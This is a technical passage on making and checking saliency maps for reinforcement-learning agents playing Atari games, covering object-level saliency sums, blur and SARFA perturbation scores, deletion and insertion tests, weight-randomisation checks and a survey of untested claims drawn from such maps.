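The map must first be scaled to the size of the original picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues enlarged theirs to 210 by 160 pixels by linear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values and slightly softens small highlights. If the preprocessing cropped the screen, the overlay must leave the cropped part blank. The first DQN's preprocessing cut 26 of 110 rows, so stretching its map over the full height would put highlights in the wrong place.

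Rosynski and colleagues laid the game screen over the map at 50% opacity, with positive gradients in green and negative ones in red. A constant blend makes objects easy to recognise, but a bright brick with no saliency still looks bright. It is clearer to let the opacity follow the saliency:

shown = (1 − D) · grey screen + D · colour

A pixel with zero saliency then looks as it does in the game. The screen should be grey because Breakout's wall has red and green bricks, which a viewer could mistake for highlights.

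### Adding up saliency by object

Grouping pixels by object avoids the need for a threshold. It requires a label for each pixel, such as ball, paddle, brick or background, and a rule for combining the values within each object. The obvious rules are the mean and the sum, and dividing each sum by the map's total gives the object share:

| Object | Mean | Sum | Object share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.9 | 3.6 | 11% |
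| Paddle | 0.3 | 9.0 | 28% |
| Bricks | 0.02 | 20.0 | 61% |

Ranking by mean puts the ball first and the bricks last, and ranking by sum reverses the order. Both rankings are correct, because the mean measures how sensitive the output is to a typical pixel of the object, while the sum measures how far the output could move if every pixel of the object changed slightly, each in its most effective direction. If each pixel changes by up to 0.01, the output could move by about 0.036 for the ball and 0.2 for the bricks. Adding the signed gradients gives the response to brightening the whole object evenly, which may be close to zero even when the mean and sum of the absolute values are large.

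Object shares also depend on what else is on the screen. If the agent clears half the wall and the gradients stay the same, the bricks' share falls from 61% to 44% and the ball's rises from 11% to 16%. A graph of shares over a game would seem to show the agent relying more on the ball.

The background can have an even larger effect. A saliency of 0.005 on every black pixel would be almost invisible next to the ball's 0.9, but it would add up to 30.1, or 48% of the new total. The ball's share would drop to 6%. A table of shares should therefore state whether the total includes the background.

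Plain gradients also don't add up to the output, so a ball's 11% share of a plain gradient map doesn't mean the ball is responsible for 11% of the Q-value. Sums from LRP maps can be read that way, but only under the rules LRP uses to divide the output.

### Drawing the boundary of an object

Researchers often use rectangles instead of the exact outlines of objects. Atrey and colleagues define an object's saliency as the mean saliency within a box centred on it. They worked with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that provides each object's position. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, they used boxes of 7 by 7 pixels for the player and the enemies and 25 by 15 for the score.

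Averaging saliency over a box lowers the mean for a small object because the box also includes background pixels. The four-pixel ball has a mean of 0.9 on its own pixels but 0.07 over a 7 by 7 box. This matters when comparing objects of different sizes, but not when comparing one enemy with another in boxes of the same size.

Lapuschkin and colleagues add two pixels of padding on each side of the ball and the paddle. If the example's ball is 2 by 2 pixels and its paddle 15 by 2, the padded boxes cover 36 and 114 pixels, and their mean saliencies become 0.10 and 0.08. The ball's mean was three times the paddle's without padding but is now only slightly higher. However, padding also captures gradients just outside an object's edge, which often occur around a ball. Researchers can check whether a ranking depends on the boundary by computing the means with and without padding.

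Overlapping objects also need a rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the ball only when it was below the wall, and the paddle only when its box did not overlap the ball's. This keeps the measurements separate, but it leaves out the paddle when the ball reaches it, which may be when the paddle matters most.

### The hierarchical attention profile

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* combines object sums from many screens into a hierarchical attention profile. "Attention" here means saliency and does not refer to an attention layer in the network. For an object o, the profile is

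h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x), with Rₒ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) over the pixels p of object o

Here x runs over N labelled frame stacks, and k runs over selected units in the network's last hidden layer. Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output, and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the relevance of pixel p to that unit. LRP first divides the output among the 512 hidden units, and the method keeps the smallest set of units that accounts for at least 90% of the relevance. The method then makes a pixel map for each of these units, weights each map by its unit's relevance, and adds up the values on each object.

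Suppose three hidden units have relevances of 6, 3 and 1. The first two make up 90% of the total, so the method drops the third. Suppose also that the first unit's map gives 0.5 to the ball and 0.2 to the bricks, and the second unit's gives 0.1 and 0.8. Weighting each map by its unit's relevance and adding them gives the ball 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3 and the bricks 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. The 90% cutoff applies to hidden units, so it does not remove weak pixels from the maps as a pixel threshold would.

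For gradient maps, the study leaves out the selection of units and normalises each map before adding up the saliency on each object.

The study uses 50 labelled stacks per game, drawn from the play of ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents. The labels for moving objects come from the console's memory, which stores their coordinates. Each stack must show every object, with no overlaps. All agents receive the same 50 stacks, so differences between their profiles come from the networks rather than the situations they reached. Varying the number of stacks from 5 to 200 changed the values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few stacks. However, 50 stacks represent only 50 decisions, or little more than three seconds of play, and the rule against overlap excludes many of the moments when the ball touches something.

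Because the profile sums saliency over pixels, it favors large objects. Doubling the size of the ball in the study's own version of Pong substantially raised the ball's share of the profile even in an untrained network, so the increase could not reflect anything the agent had learned. The bricks' share of about 60% in trained DQN agents may likewise partly reflect the size of the wall. In the three-object example, the bricks have 61% of the saliency although each brick pixel has only 1/45 the saliency of a ball pixel. But the size of the wall cannot explain why the bricks' share was only about 20% for A2C and PPO agents on the same screens, so the comparison between agents is more informative than either percentage alone.

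### Tracking Breakout objects during training

Lapuschkin and colleagues had tracked objects in this way six years earlier. They trained a DQN on Breakout for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates, saved a copy after each epoch and repeated the training six times. They then had a fully trained network play 2,000 frames, and gave 500 early and 500 late frames to every saved copy. They wanted to see whether a network recognises the value of a tunnel before it can dig one, which they could not have measured on screens from its own play.

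They used LRP and measured relative relevance:

r = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

Dividing an object's mean relevance by the mean relevance of the whole frame corrects for the object's size. It also corrects for differences in training, since better-trained networks have higher Q-values and therefore higher total relevance. In the three-object example, the ratio would be about 195 for the ball, 65 for the paddle and 4.3 for the bricks.

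The ball's relative relevance rose first, before the networks could play moderately well, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. After 40 to 50 epochs, relevance began to shift to the tunnel, defined as the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall. This shift levelled off at around epoch 80. A network with only one fully connected layer, which returned about three balls in four, picked out the ball and the paddle very early, but the tunnel never became prominent.

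The shift to the tunnel also depended on how many past game situations the DQN agent's training memory could hold. With room for 50,000 situations, the shift began earlier and was more gradual than with room for a million. With five million, it came later and more abruptly, and the tunnel ended up with more relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that clumsy early games stay in a large memory for longer, while a small memory holds too few examples of advanced play.

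They interpret the rise in the tunnel's relevance as the emergence of a strategy, which is consistent with the agents beginning to try to dig tunnels at about the same point in training. But their LRP rule for the first layer makes the location of the relevance uncertain. To let black pixels receive relevance, the rule divides each unit's relevance over its 8 by 8 patch according to the squared weights, regardless of what is in the patch. A tunnel one brick wide is only about four pixels wide, so patches over it also include neighbouring bricks or the side wall, and some of the tunnel's relevance may come from those.

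Gradient maps of the same networks showed no rise in saliency on the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues combined the gradients of the four frames at each pixel by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The saliency followed the ball but lay mostly around it, and it did not highlight the tunnel in any of the six runs. The researchers conclude that LRP gives the clearer picture and that gradient maps miss the change in strategy. But both results may be accurate, because the Q-value could depend on the tunnel being open and yet barely respond to slight changes in the brightness of its pixels. Flat gradient saliency on the tunnel is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it.

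### Selecting frames and reporting the map

One minute of play produces 900 maps, so a researcher who browses through them can find an example to support almost any explanation of the agent's behavior. It is safer to select maps by a rule chosen before looking at them, such as taking every hundredth decision or every screen on which the ball is falling.

For maps that explain an action, the rule can favour moments when the choice of action matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues measure how much the choice matters by dividing the gap between the largest and smallest Q-values by the largest. In their trained Breakout network, this measure was near zero except when a falling ball reached a height at which the agent had to act. The measure doesn't work when the largest Q-value is near or below zero, as can happen in Pong, where the undivided gap works better.

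A published map should come with the following information:

- the scalar, meaning the output whose gradient the map shows, such as the log-probability of the chosen action
- the gradient variant, with its baseline or layer if it has one
- any smoothing and its settings
- how the map treats signs and the four frames of the stack
- the scaling, with the largest raw value and any clipping or gamma correction
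- the threshold rule and the number of pixels it leaves
- for object measurements, the boundaries used, the choice of mean, sum or share, and the treatment of the background
- the number of frames, whose play they came from and the rule for selecting them

A caption can fit most of this into a few lines: "These maps are for a DQN agent playing Breakout. They show the absolute plain gradient of the chosen action's Q-value minus the mean Q-value, for the newest frame only. We did not smooth, clip or threshold them. We scaled them together over 900 decisions of the agent's own play, where the largest raw value was 0.9, and show every hundredth decision."

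## Checking the map against the network

Even a fully documented map can misrepresent the network. Two checks need little more than the trained network and some recorded screens. One is to hide part of a screen and see whether the output changes as the map suggests. The other is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes.

### Blurring one region at a time

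Greydanus and colleagues hide a region by blurring it. Let x be the current screen, B a blurred copy of the whole screen and M a soft round mask centred on pixel (i, j). The altered screen is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · B

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Near the centre of the mask x′ shows the blurred copy, and far from it the original. The saliency of the location is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits z:

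S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ(x) − zₐ(x′))²

For the critic, the formula uses the change in the state value instead. Greydanus and colleagues prefer a blur to a block of one colour, which would add edges and colour that were not on the screen. They say that blurring the ball in Pong gives the policy less precise information about the ball's location.

Blurring nearly removes a small ball but hardly changes the middle of a large block of equally bright bricks. With a blur width of 3 pixels, a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels keeps only about 7% of its brightness. When the ball scores high and the bricks score low, the comparison is therefore between nearly deleting the ball and slightly softening the bricks.

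Greydanus and colleagues also relate their score to the gradient, since the difference between two outputs is a finite-difference estimate of the slope in the direction from x to x′. They suggest that their maps are easier to interpret because a person can recognise the change made in this direction, but usually not a change made in the gradient's direction.

To first order, the change in a logit is

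zₐ(x′) − zₐ(x) ≈ Σₚ gₐ(p) · M(p) · (B(p) − x(p))

where gₐ(p) is the plain gradient of that logit at pixel p. The right-hand side multiplies the gradient by the difference between the blurred and the real screen, then adds up the result under the mask. One backward pass per logit is therefore enough to predict the score of every location. If the predictions are close to the measured scores, the two methods agree and the blur map adds little except smoothing. If they are far apart, the network responds to the blur in a way that its slope at the real screen does not reveal.

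Measuring the scores takes much more computation than predicting them. Greydanus and colleagues score every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80 by 80 screen gives 16 × 16 = 256 locations. Each location needs its own forward pass, and the unaltered screen needs one more. A minute of play at 15 decisions a second therefore requires about 230,000 forward passes, whereas gradient maps need 900 forward and 900 backward passes.

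### When hiding and the gradient disagree

The two methods can disagree even when neither is wrong. If the output has levelled off, as with the white pixel in the one-pixel network, the gradient is zero although hiding the pixel changes the output a great deal. On an empty stretch of black background, the blur score is exactly zero because blurring black leaves it black, but the gradient may be large because a new bright pixel there would change the output.

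The gradient and the test of hiding one location at a time can both miss cues that the network uses. Suppose two cues a and b are each fully present (a = b = 1) and the output is min(a + b, 1). The gradient is zero for both, and hiding either one leaves the output at 1. Only hiding both reveals that the network uses them. With 256 locations there are 32,640 pairs to try, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical.

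Hiding an object measures a real change in the output, but it may not settle a disagreement, because the game may never draw the altered screen. The ball disappears whenever the player misses it, so the network's training included screens without a ball. Removing the ball from all four frames therefore gives a fairly natural input, but removing it from only the newest frame does not. A Breakout screen without a paddle never occurs, and training did not determine what the network should do with one. If hiding the paddle changes the output a lot, the network may be sensitive to the missing paddle, or it may merely behave erratically on strange screens.

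Two further measurements help to separate these cases. One is to hide the region gradually, at a tenth, a quarter, a half and then full strength. If the output barely changes at first and then falls steadily, this suggests that it had levelled off. The other is to repeat the test with a fill other than grey, such as black, a blur or the same patch from another recorded screen. The finding is more reliable if the region matters under every fill than if it matters only under grey.

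### SARFA and the chosen action

SARFA, the perturbation method that *Explain Your Move* proposes, is meant to isolate the chosen action, whereas the blur score also counts changes that every action shares. Huber and colleagues give its formulas. SARFA turns the logits or Q-values into probabilities P with a softmax and measures how much the probability of the chosen action a falls when part of the screen is hidden:

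Δp = P(a | x) − P(a | x′)

It then checks whether the hiding also rearranged the other actions. It rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, before and after, and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, a number that is zero if the two sets match and grows as they differ:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The last line computes the score as the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is high only if both are high. If hiding an enemy lowers the chosen action's probability by 0.3 and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other actions, K is 1 and the score is 0.46. If hiding it also makes two other actions swap relative probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, K falls to 0.36 and the score to 0.33.

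The three-input version of Pong shows the difference from the blur score. The chosen action is "up", with b = 0.6, p = 0.4 and s = 1. Suppose hiding the game score sets s to 0, and hiding the ball makes the network treat it as if it were at mid-height, b = 0.5.

| Hidden input | Sum of squared logit changes, halved | SARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Game score | 6 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The first measure ranks the game score far above the ball, though the digits have no influence on the move. SARFA gives them zero.

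For a DQN, the softmax makes SARFA scores depend on the scale of the rewards. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, however small its lead. In Seaquest the average lead was about 0.04, which for two actions corresponds to probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Hiding something that reverses the choice might change the probability by only 0.02. In a game with larger rewards, the same reversal could produce a score near the maximum. SARFA scores are therefore hard to compare between games, or between agents whose rewards have different scales.

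SARFA also doesn't specify how to hide a region. *Explain Your Move* used a blur for Atari and removed whole pieces for chess, so the caveats about unnatural screens apply to SARFA too.

### Deletion and insertion

Hiding one region at a time produces another map to compare with the first. Deletion and insertion tests use hiding to evaluate an existing map, whatever method produced it. Both tests change pixels in order of saliency, starting with the most salient. Deletion starts from the real screen and replaces pixels, which should make the output fall quickly if the map is good. Insertion starts from a blank or random screen and restores the real pixels, which should make the output rise quickly.

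```
a     = action the map explains            # stays fixed
order = pixel positions, most salient first
cut   = copy of x                          # deletion
new   = copy of fill                       # insertion
record y(cut) and y(new) for action a
for each batch of 84 positions in order:
    cut[batch] = fill[batch]               # in all four frames
    new[batch] = x[batch]
    record y(cut) and y(new) for action a
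compute the area under each curve
```

An 84 by 84 screen has 7,056 positions, so batches of 84 give 84 steps. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is roughly the average output during the test.

Suppose the ball contributes 0.6 to an output, the paddle 0.3, the bricks 0.1 and the background nothing. With one object per step, the two tests grade two maps as follows:

| Order of the map | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) |
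|---|---|---|
| Ball, paddle, bricks, background | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Background, bricks, paddle, ball | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When contributions are additive, as they are here, the two tests give the same information, so running both is redundant. They can disagree when the effect of one object depends on another.

Running these tests on a gradient map requires deciding how to treat its signs. Sorting by absolute value puts an enemy near the top if its pixels have large gradients, even if its presence lowers the Q-value. Deleting the enemy then raises the output, and the map scores badly even though the network does respond to the enemy. Sorting by signed gradient doesn't fully solve this, because a positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the output, which doesn't show whether keeping the object would. Gradient times the difference between the pixel and the fill is a better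 match, because it estimates how much the output would fall if the fill replaced the pixel.

If deleted pixels are filled with black, deleting a pixel that is already black changes nothing. A method that never highlights black pixels wastes no deletions on them, so it has an advantage over the plain gradient that has little to do with how well it identifies what the network uses. Useful controls include a map that ranks pixels at random and one that ranks bright pixels first without using the network.

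### Randomising the weights

The second kind of check changes the network instead of the screen. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced it for image classifiers. If a map shows what a network has learned, it must change when that learning is destroyed. The test replaces the output layer's weights with random ones and redraws the map, then does the same with the layer below, and continues down to the first layer. After each step, it compares the new map with the original.

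Huber and colleagues describe three measures of similarity between saliency maps. Rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness patterns in small windows. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record the direction of edges in each part of the map. They also compare the original map with a sign-reversed copy of each new map and keep the higher value, so that a map that has only switched signs does not count as different. As a baseline for dissimilar maps, they compared 100 pairs of random maps, whose average similarity was between 0.01 and 0.04.

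Such a comparison can still mislead on game screens. Suppose two maps of absolute values are both zero on the black background and positive on the ball, paddle and bricks, which together cover about 15% of the screen. Even if the object pixels' ranks in the two maps are unrelated, the rank correlation over the whole screen is about 0.99, because both maps are zero at the same background pixels. Gradient times input would therefore seem almost independent of the network's weights. Computing the correlation over object pixels alone avoids this problem and gives a value near zero in this example.

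Passing the test also shows little about a map's quality, because even a meaningless picture computed from the weights would change completely when the weights change. Huber and colleagues therefore use the test to find methods that don't work at all, and compare the rest using other measures.

### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods failed. According to Rosynski and colleagues' summary of the study, the maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM partly reconstructed the image instead of reflecting the learned model. Adebayo and colleagues compared this to edge detection, which needs no training or model.

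Such a result is plausible for game agents too, because a guided map is a sum of first-layer filters with multipliers that are never negative. Randomising the layers above the first changes the multipliers but not the filters or where they are active. The outlines should therefore survive until the last step of the test, which randomises the first layer. In a plain gradient map the multipliers can also be negative, so randomising the upper layers can reverse or cancel parts of the picture.

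Rosynski and colleagues deny that the edge-detector claim applies to deep reinforcement learning. In their introduction they say it has been shown to be inaccurate there, but in their conclusion they say more cautiously that it does not seem to apply. They did not test a network with randomised weights, which would decide the matter. Their listed experiments cover several agents, layers, past frames and an agent saved early in training. They judged the results by eye, from maps laid over the game.

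Some of the results count against the idea that the guided maps are purely edge detection. An edge detector would mark similar fish alike at every depth, but the guided maps of two Seaquest agents did not. The chaotic maps from the faulty Seaquest agent's state-value branch also suggest that the layers above the convolutions affect the maps. But random weights in those layers would also make some positions brighter than others. To show that the pattern of bright fish comes from training, one has to compare it with the pattern that an untrained or randomised network produces on the same screens.

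The disagreement is therefore between a measurement on image classifiers and a visual impression of game agents. Neither shows how much a guided map of an Atari agent depends on what the agent has learned. The test would not be hard to run, because it needs only the saved network and a set of recorded screens. Until someone runs it on the agent in question, the outlines in a guided map are weak evidence of learning.

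### Five perturbation methods on four games

Huber and colleagues applied both kinds of check to Atari agents in the 2022 journal version of their benchmark. They included no gradient methods, so their results do not directly show how plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM would rank, but they do show how the checks behave on game screens.

The study used one DQN agent for each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well, and Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states per game:

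- occlusion sensitivity, which covers one square patch at a time with a single colour
- noise sensitivity, which is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues
- RISE, which applies many random masks and averages them, weighted by the output each one produces
- LIME, which groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches, deletes random combinations of patches and fits a linear model to the results
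- SARFA

They tried 4,918 combinations of settings on sets of ten states. For each method, they kept the best-scoring settings that could produce a map in about three seconds. Since they tuned the methods with the same kind of insertion test they later used for grading, the scores probably show each method at its best.

Huber and colleagues chose insertion over deletion because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. They restored 84 pixels per step, starting from either a black screen or one of random noise, and measured the Q-value and the advantage separately, which gave four scores per map. To stop a few states with very large Q-values from dominating the results, they divided each Q-value curve by the output on the real screen. They did not divide the advantage, because doing so increased the spread. They also scored random maps as a control.

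These are the mean scores for Pac-Man, including an additional experiment in which they changed how two of the methods hide pixels:

| Map | Q-value, black start | Advantage, black start | Q-value, random start | Advantage, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
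| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

The results for occlusion sensitivity depend on the colour of its patches. With black patches, it has the highest Q-value score when the test starts from black, slightly ahead of LIME's best version at 2.83, but it scores below the random map when the test starts from noise. With grey patches, the results are reversed. The same reversal occurs in Frostbite. In both Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main experiment on the advantage with a random start. A map can therefore score well largely because the method that made it and the test hide pixels in the same way.

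The ranking of the methods also depends on which output is measured. With a black start, SARFA came first on the advantage in every game except Breakout, but occlusion sensitivity came first on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite, with a version of LIME close behind in both. None of the SARFA maps of Pac-Man that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the game score, whereas all the other methods often did. This fits the distinction between advantage and state value, because a player doesn't need the score to choose a move in Pac-Man, but it is a good indicator of how well the game is going.

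Breakout was an exception to most of these patterns. On the Q-value with a black start, the three versions of LIME scored between 5.8 and 7.5, compared with 3.2 for occlusion sensitivity and 2.1 for the random map. But the standard deviations were larger than the means, and with only one agent per game, it is hard to know whether the exception is due to Breakout or to that agent.

Every Q-value curve ends at 1 once the whole screen is restored, so a score of 3.08 means that many partly restored screens had much higher Q-values than the full screen. In Pac-Man, this could happen because a map with signs puts the ghosts last if they lower the Q-value. The network then first receives a maze without ghosts, for which it predicts high future reward. The blur method squares its changes, which places harmful objects among the most salient and may partly explain its low scores. The high Q-values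 could also come from erratic responses to mostly black screens, and the insertion score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

In the weight randomisation test, most methods depended clearly on the learned weights. LIME's maps had similar edges before and after randomisation, probably because it used the same patches each time. The blur method depended little on the output layer, which turns the network's internal summary into a preference for one action. Huber and colleagues traced this to the method's formula. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend strongly on the output layer.

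A map that adds up squared changes over all the actions can be insensitive to the output weights. If hiding a region changes the last hidden layer by Δh, each output changes by wₐ · Δh, where wₐ holds that output's weights. For random weights, the sum of the squared changes is on average proportional to the squared length of Δh, so the map is bright wherever hiding changes the hidden layer a lot, whatever the output weights are. For a single action, the sign and size of wₐ · Δh depend on the particular weights. A gradient map that adds up the squared gradients of all the logits could have the same weakness, which is another reason to choose one output.

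### Deletion during play

Helmboldt ran a deletion test that did include gradient methods, on the two Breakout agents that scored about 38 and 380 points. The work is a careful master's thesis from Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, but nobody has repeated it yet, so its results are tentative.

Helmboldt deleted pixels while the agent was playing. At each decision, the program computed a map from the real frame stack, turned a fixed percentage of the most salient pixels black and let the agent act on the altered stack. The agent played one game at each percentage, up to 10%. Helmboldt measured each method by the smallest percentage at which the agent's score fell to 5% of its normal level. For the stronger agent, a score that low is no better than random play.

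| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb patches | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| LIME, Quickshift patches | not reached | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

With LRP, removing about 35 of the 7,056 pixels per frame, covering the ball and part of the paddle, was enough to stop the stronger agent from playing. With the plain gradient, it took about 106 pixels, and the maps marked the ball on some screens but missed it on others, so the ball flickered. Grad-CAM removed large patches near the ball and paddle from the stronger agent's view, as expected from its coarse grid. For the weaker agent, it removed only a strip at the very top of the screen. The thesis's version of guided Grad-CAM multiplied Grad-CAM by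 the plain gradient, so the table includes no test of guided backpropagation.

The plain gradient did better here than its reputation for noise suggests. It also did better than guided Grad-CAM, whose tidier maps, Helmboldt points out, look nicer to the human eye but are less accurate. LRP's lead is harder to interpret because of the black fill. The gradient around a ball often falls on black pixels next to it, and turning these black uses up part of the pixel allowance without changing the image. An LRP rule that gives black pixels no relevance avoids this problem. Repeating the test with a different fill would show how much of LRP's lead remains.

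Testing during play also measures the fragility of the agent along with the quality of the map. The agent loses a turn if it misses one ball, and every mistake leads to screens it would not otherwise have reached. With one game per percentage, the weaker agent's curves swung widely, in some cases to twice its normal score. A method counts as successful the first time its curve touches the threshold, so a method with an unsteady curve can succeed by luck. The 1.6% for guided Grad-CAM comes from such a downward swing, and most of its scores at higher percentages were above the threshold again. Using recorded frames and several games per setting would give more reliable numbers.

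The strangest result came from RISE, a perturbation method. It removed a patch of bricks on the right and left the ball and paddle fully visible, yet both agents' performance collapsed. Helmboldt concludes that the agents use those bricks as points of reference. A hole there may instead disrupt the network because it rarely occurs in play. Removing other patches of the same size would help decide between these explanations.

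### Criteria that disagree

The conflicting scores are part of a wider problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) expresses eight published criteria in a common mathematical form and sorts them into three groups. Some criteria require the attributions to predict how much the output will change. Others, including deletion, require the output to fall when the highlighted inputs are disturbed. The rest, including insertion, require the highlighted inputs to support the output alone, or the output to stay the same when the other inputs change. The paper proves, for three example criteria, that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

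In an invented example, a Space Invaders screen contains an alien to aim at, a shield above the player's ship and a missile that the shield will stop. The Q-value of firing is 1.0 on the full screen. One saliency map ranks the alien first, while another ranks the shield first.

| First object in the map | Q-value after deleting it | Q-value with only that object |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.6 | 1.0 |
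| Shield | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The deletion test gives a better score to the map that ranks the shield first, because without the shield the missile hits the ship. The insertion test gives a better score to the map that ranks the alien first, because the missile isn't on the screen yet, so the shield has nothing to stop. The results don't conflict, since deletion measures the effect of removing an object from the full frame and insertion measures the effect of adding it to a mostly empty one.

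The same criterion can favour different maps depending on the size of the disturbance. Infidelity, one of the criteria that Shanklin and colleagues discuss, multiplies each attribution by the change in its input to predict the change in output, then squares the prediction's error. For the white pixel whose output has levelled off, the plain gradient is 0 and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives 1. If the pixel dims by 0.1, the output stays the same, so the plain gradient's error is 0 and that of integrated gradients is 0.01. If the pixel turns black, the output falls by 1, so the plain gradient's error is 1 and that of integrated gradients is 0. The plain gradient is therefore faithful to the effect of small changes but not to the effect of removing the pixel.

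Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful is not enough unless someone specifies what the explanation means. Their case study is about the reasons banks give for refusing credit, and their proof shows that reversals can happen but not how often. The Pac-Man scores suggest that reversals are not rare for Atari agents.

Saliency methods can also score about the same on a test while highlighting different inputs. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) compared the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, choosing one stop at a time. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input. With each method, disturbing the most salient customer changed the network's next choice in roughly half of all steps, and the methods' averages over six versions of the network differed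 by no more than 0.02. But for the networks with a standard attention encoder, the gradient assigned about 60% of its total saliency to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients assigned its largest share, over 40%, to delivery times.

A likely reason is that the methods differed on which property of a customer mattered, but the test disturbed each customer's demand and delivery time together, so it couldn't show which of the two the network was using. An Atari test that deletes a position from all four frames at once has the same limitation. Two maps that mark the same ball positions as important, but in different frames, will get the same score. Testing that difference requires deleting pixels from one frame at a time.

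Afifi also repeated the deletion test on networks with random weights. In the attention networks, disturbing the top customer changed the choice in 47% of steps with trained weights and 27% with random ones. In the other two designs, it changed the choice in only 12% to 14% of steps with random weights. Afifi concludes that part of the attention networks' saliency comes from their architecture. However, the disturbance lowered the log-probability of the chosen stop by an average of only 0.01 in the random attention networks, compared with 6.18 in the trained ones. The random networks' choices may have changed so often because their leading options were almost tied. An Atari version of this control should therefore record how much the output changes as well as whether the action changes.

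## Turning the map into a claim that can fail

Even a faithful map shows only which pixels an output depends on, not why the agent acts. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Atrey and colleagues cite a 2015 claim by Bogdanovic and colleagues that an agent "correctly ignores" a line of distant cars and focuses on the more dangerous ones nearby. The map could show at most that the output was less sensitive to the distant cars' pixels. The claim also implies that the network recognises cars, judges how dangerous they are and acts on that judgement. An agent that responded weakly to everything in the upper right of the screen could produce the same map.

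### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how often researchers check such claims. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for agents, and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

| Kind of map | Claims | Propose an explanation | Tested further |
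|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object removal | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention layer | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

The three tests were simple. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, so they let it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In the other two tests, Annasamy and Sycara changed something on the screen to see whether an agent had memorised its route or its shots.

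The zero for plain gradients is weaker evidence about the field than it seems, because 17 of the 21 claims come from one 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, and the survey covers only work up to 2019. However, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the maps as mainly an exploratory tool for agents and lists only two earlier studies that analysed them systematically.

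### Three ways a reading goes wrong

Atrey and colleagues identify three common problems, starting with subjectivity. A saliency method doesn't define ideas such as "aiming", so each viewer supplies a definition. In Enduro, the player has to pass a set number of cars each day. Yang and colleagues saw the bright area move from the cars to the counter when 13 cars remained, and wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another viewer might say that the counter helps the network predict when the rewards will stop. The map fits both descriptions equally well, and nobody has given a way to measure celebration.

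Other claims can't be refuted by any observation. Atrey and colleagues give the example of the Seaquest diver "misunderstood as an enemy", and Yang and colleagues' readings of several maps have the same problem. They took a bright spot on the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man to mean that the agent had detected them, and a spot on an empty tunnel exit to mean that it was predicting where the player would come out. In Enduro, when smog hid the road and the spot fell on an empty area, they concluded that the agent's attention had strayed. With all three explanations available, any position of the spot fits the idea that the agent looks at what matters. To make the tunnel claim testable, a researcher could state beforehand that the exit will light up on, say, 80% of tunnel entries and rarely at other times.

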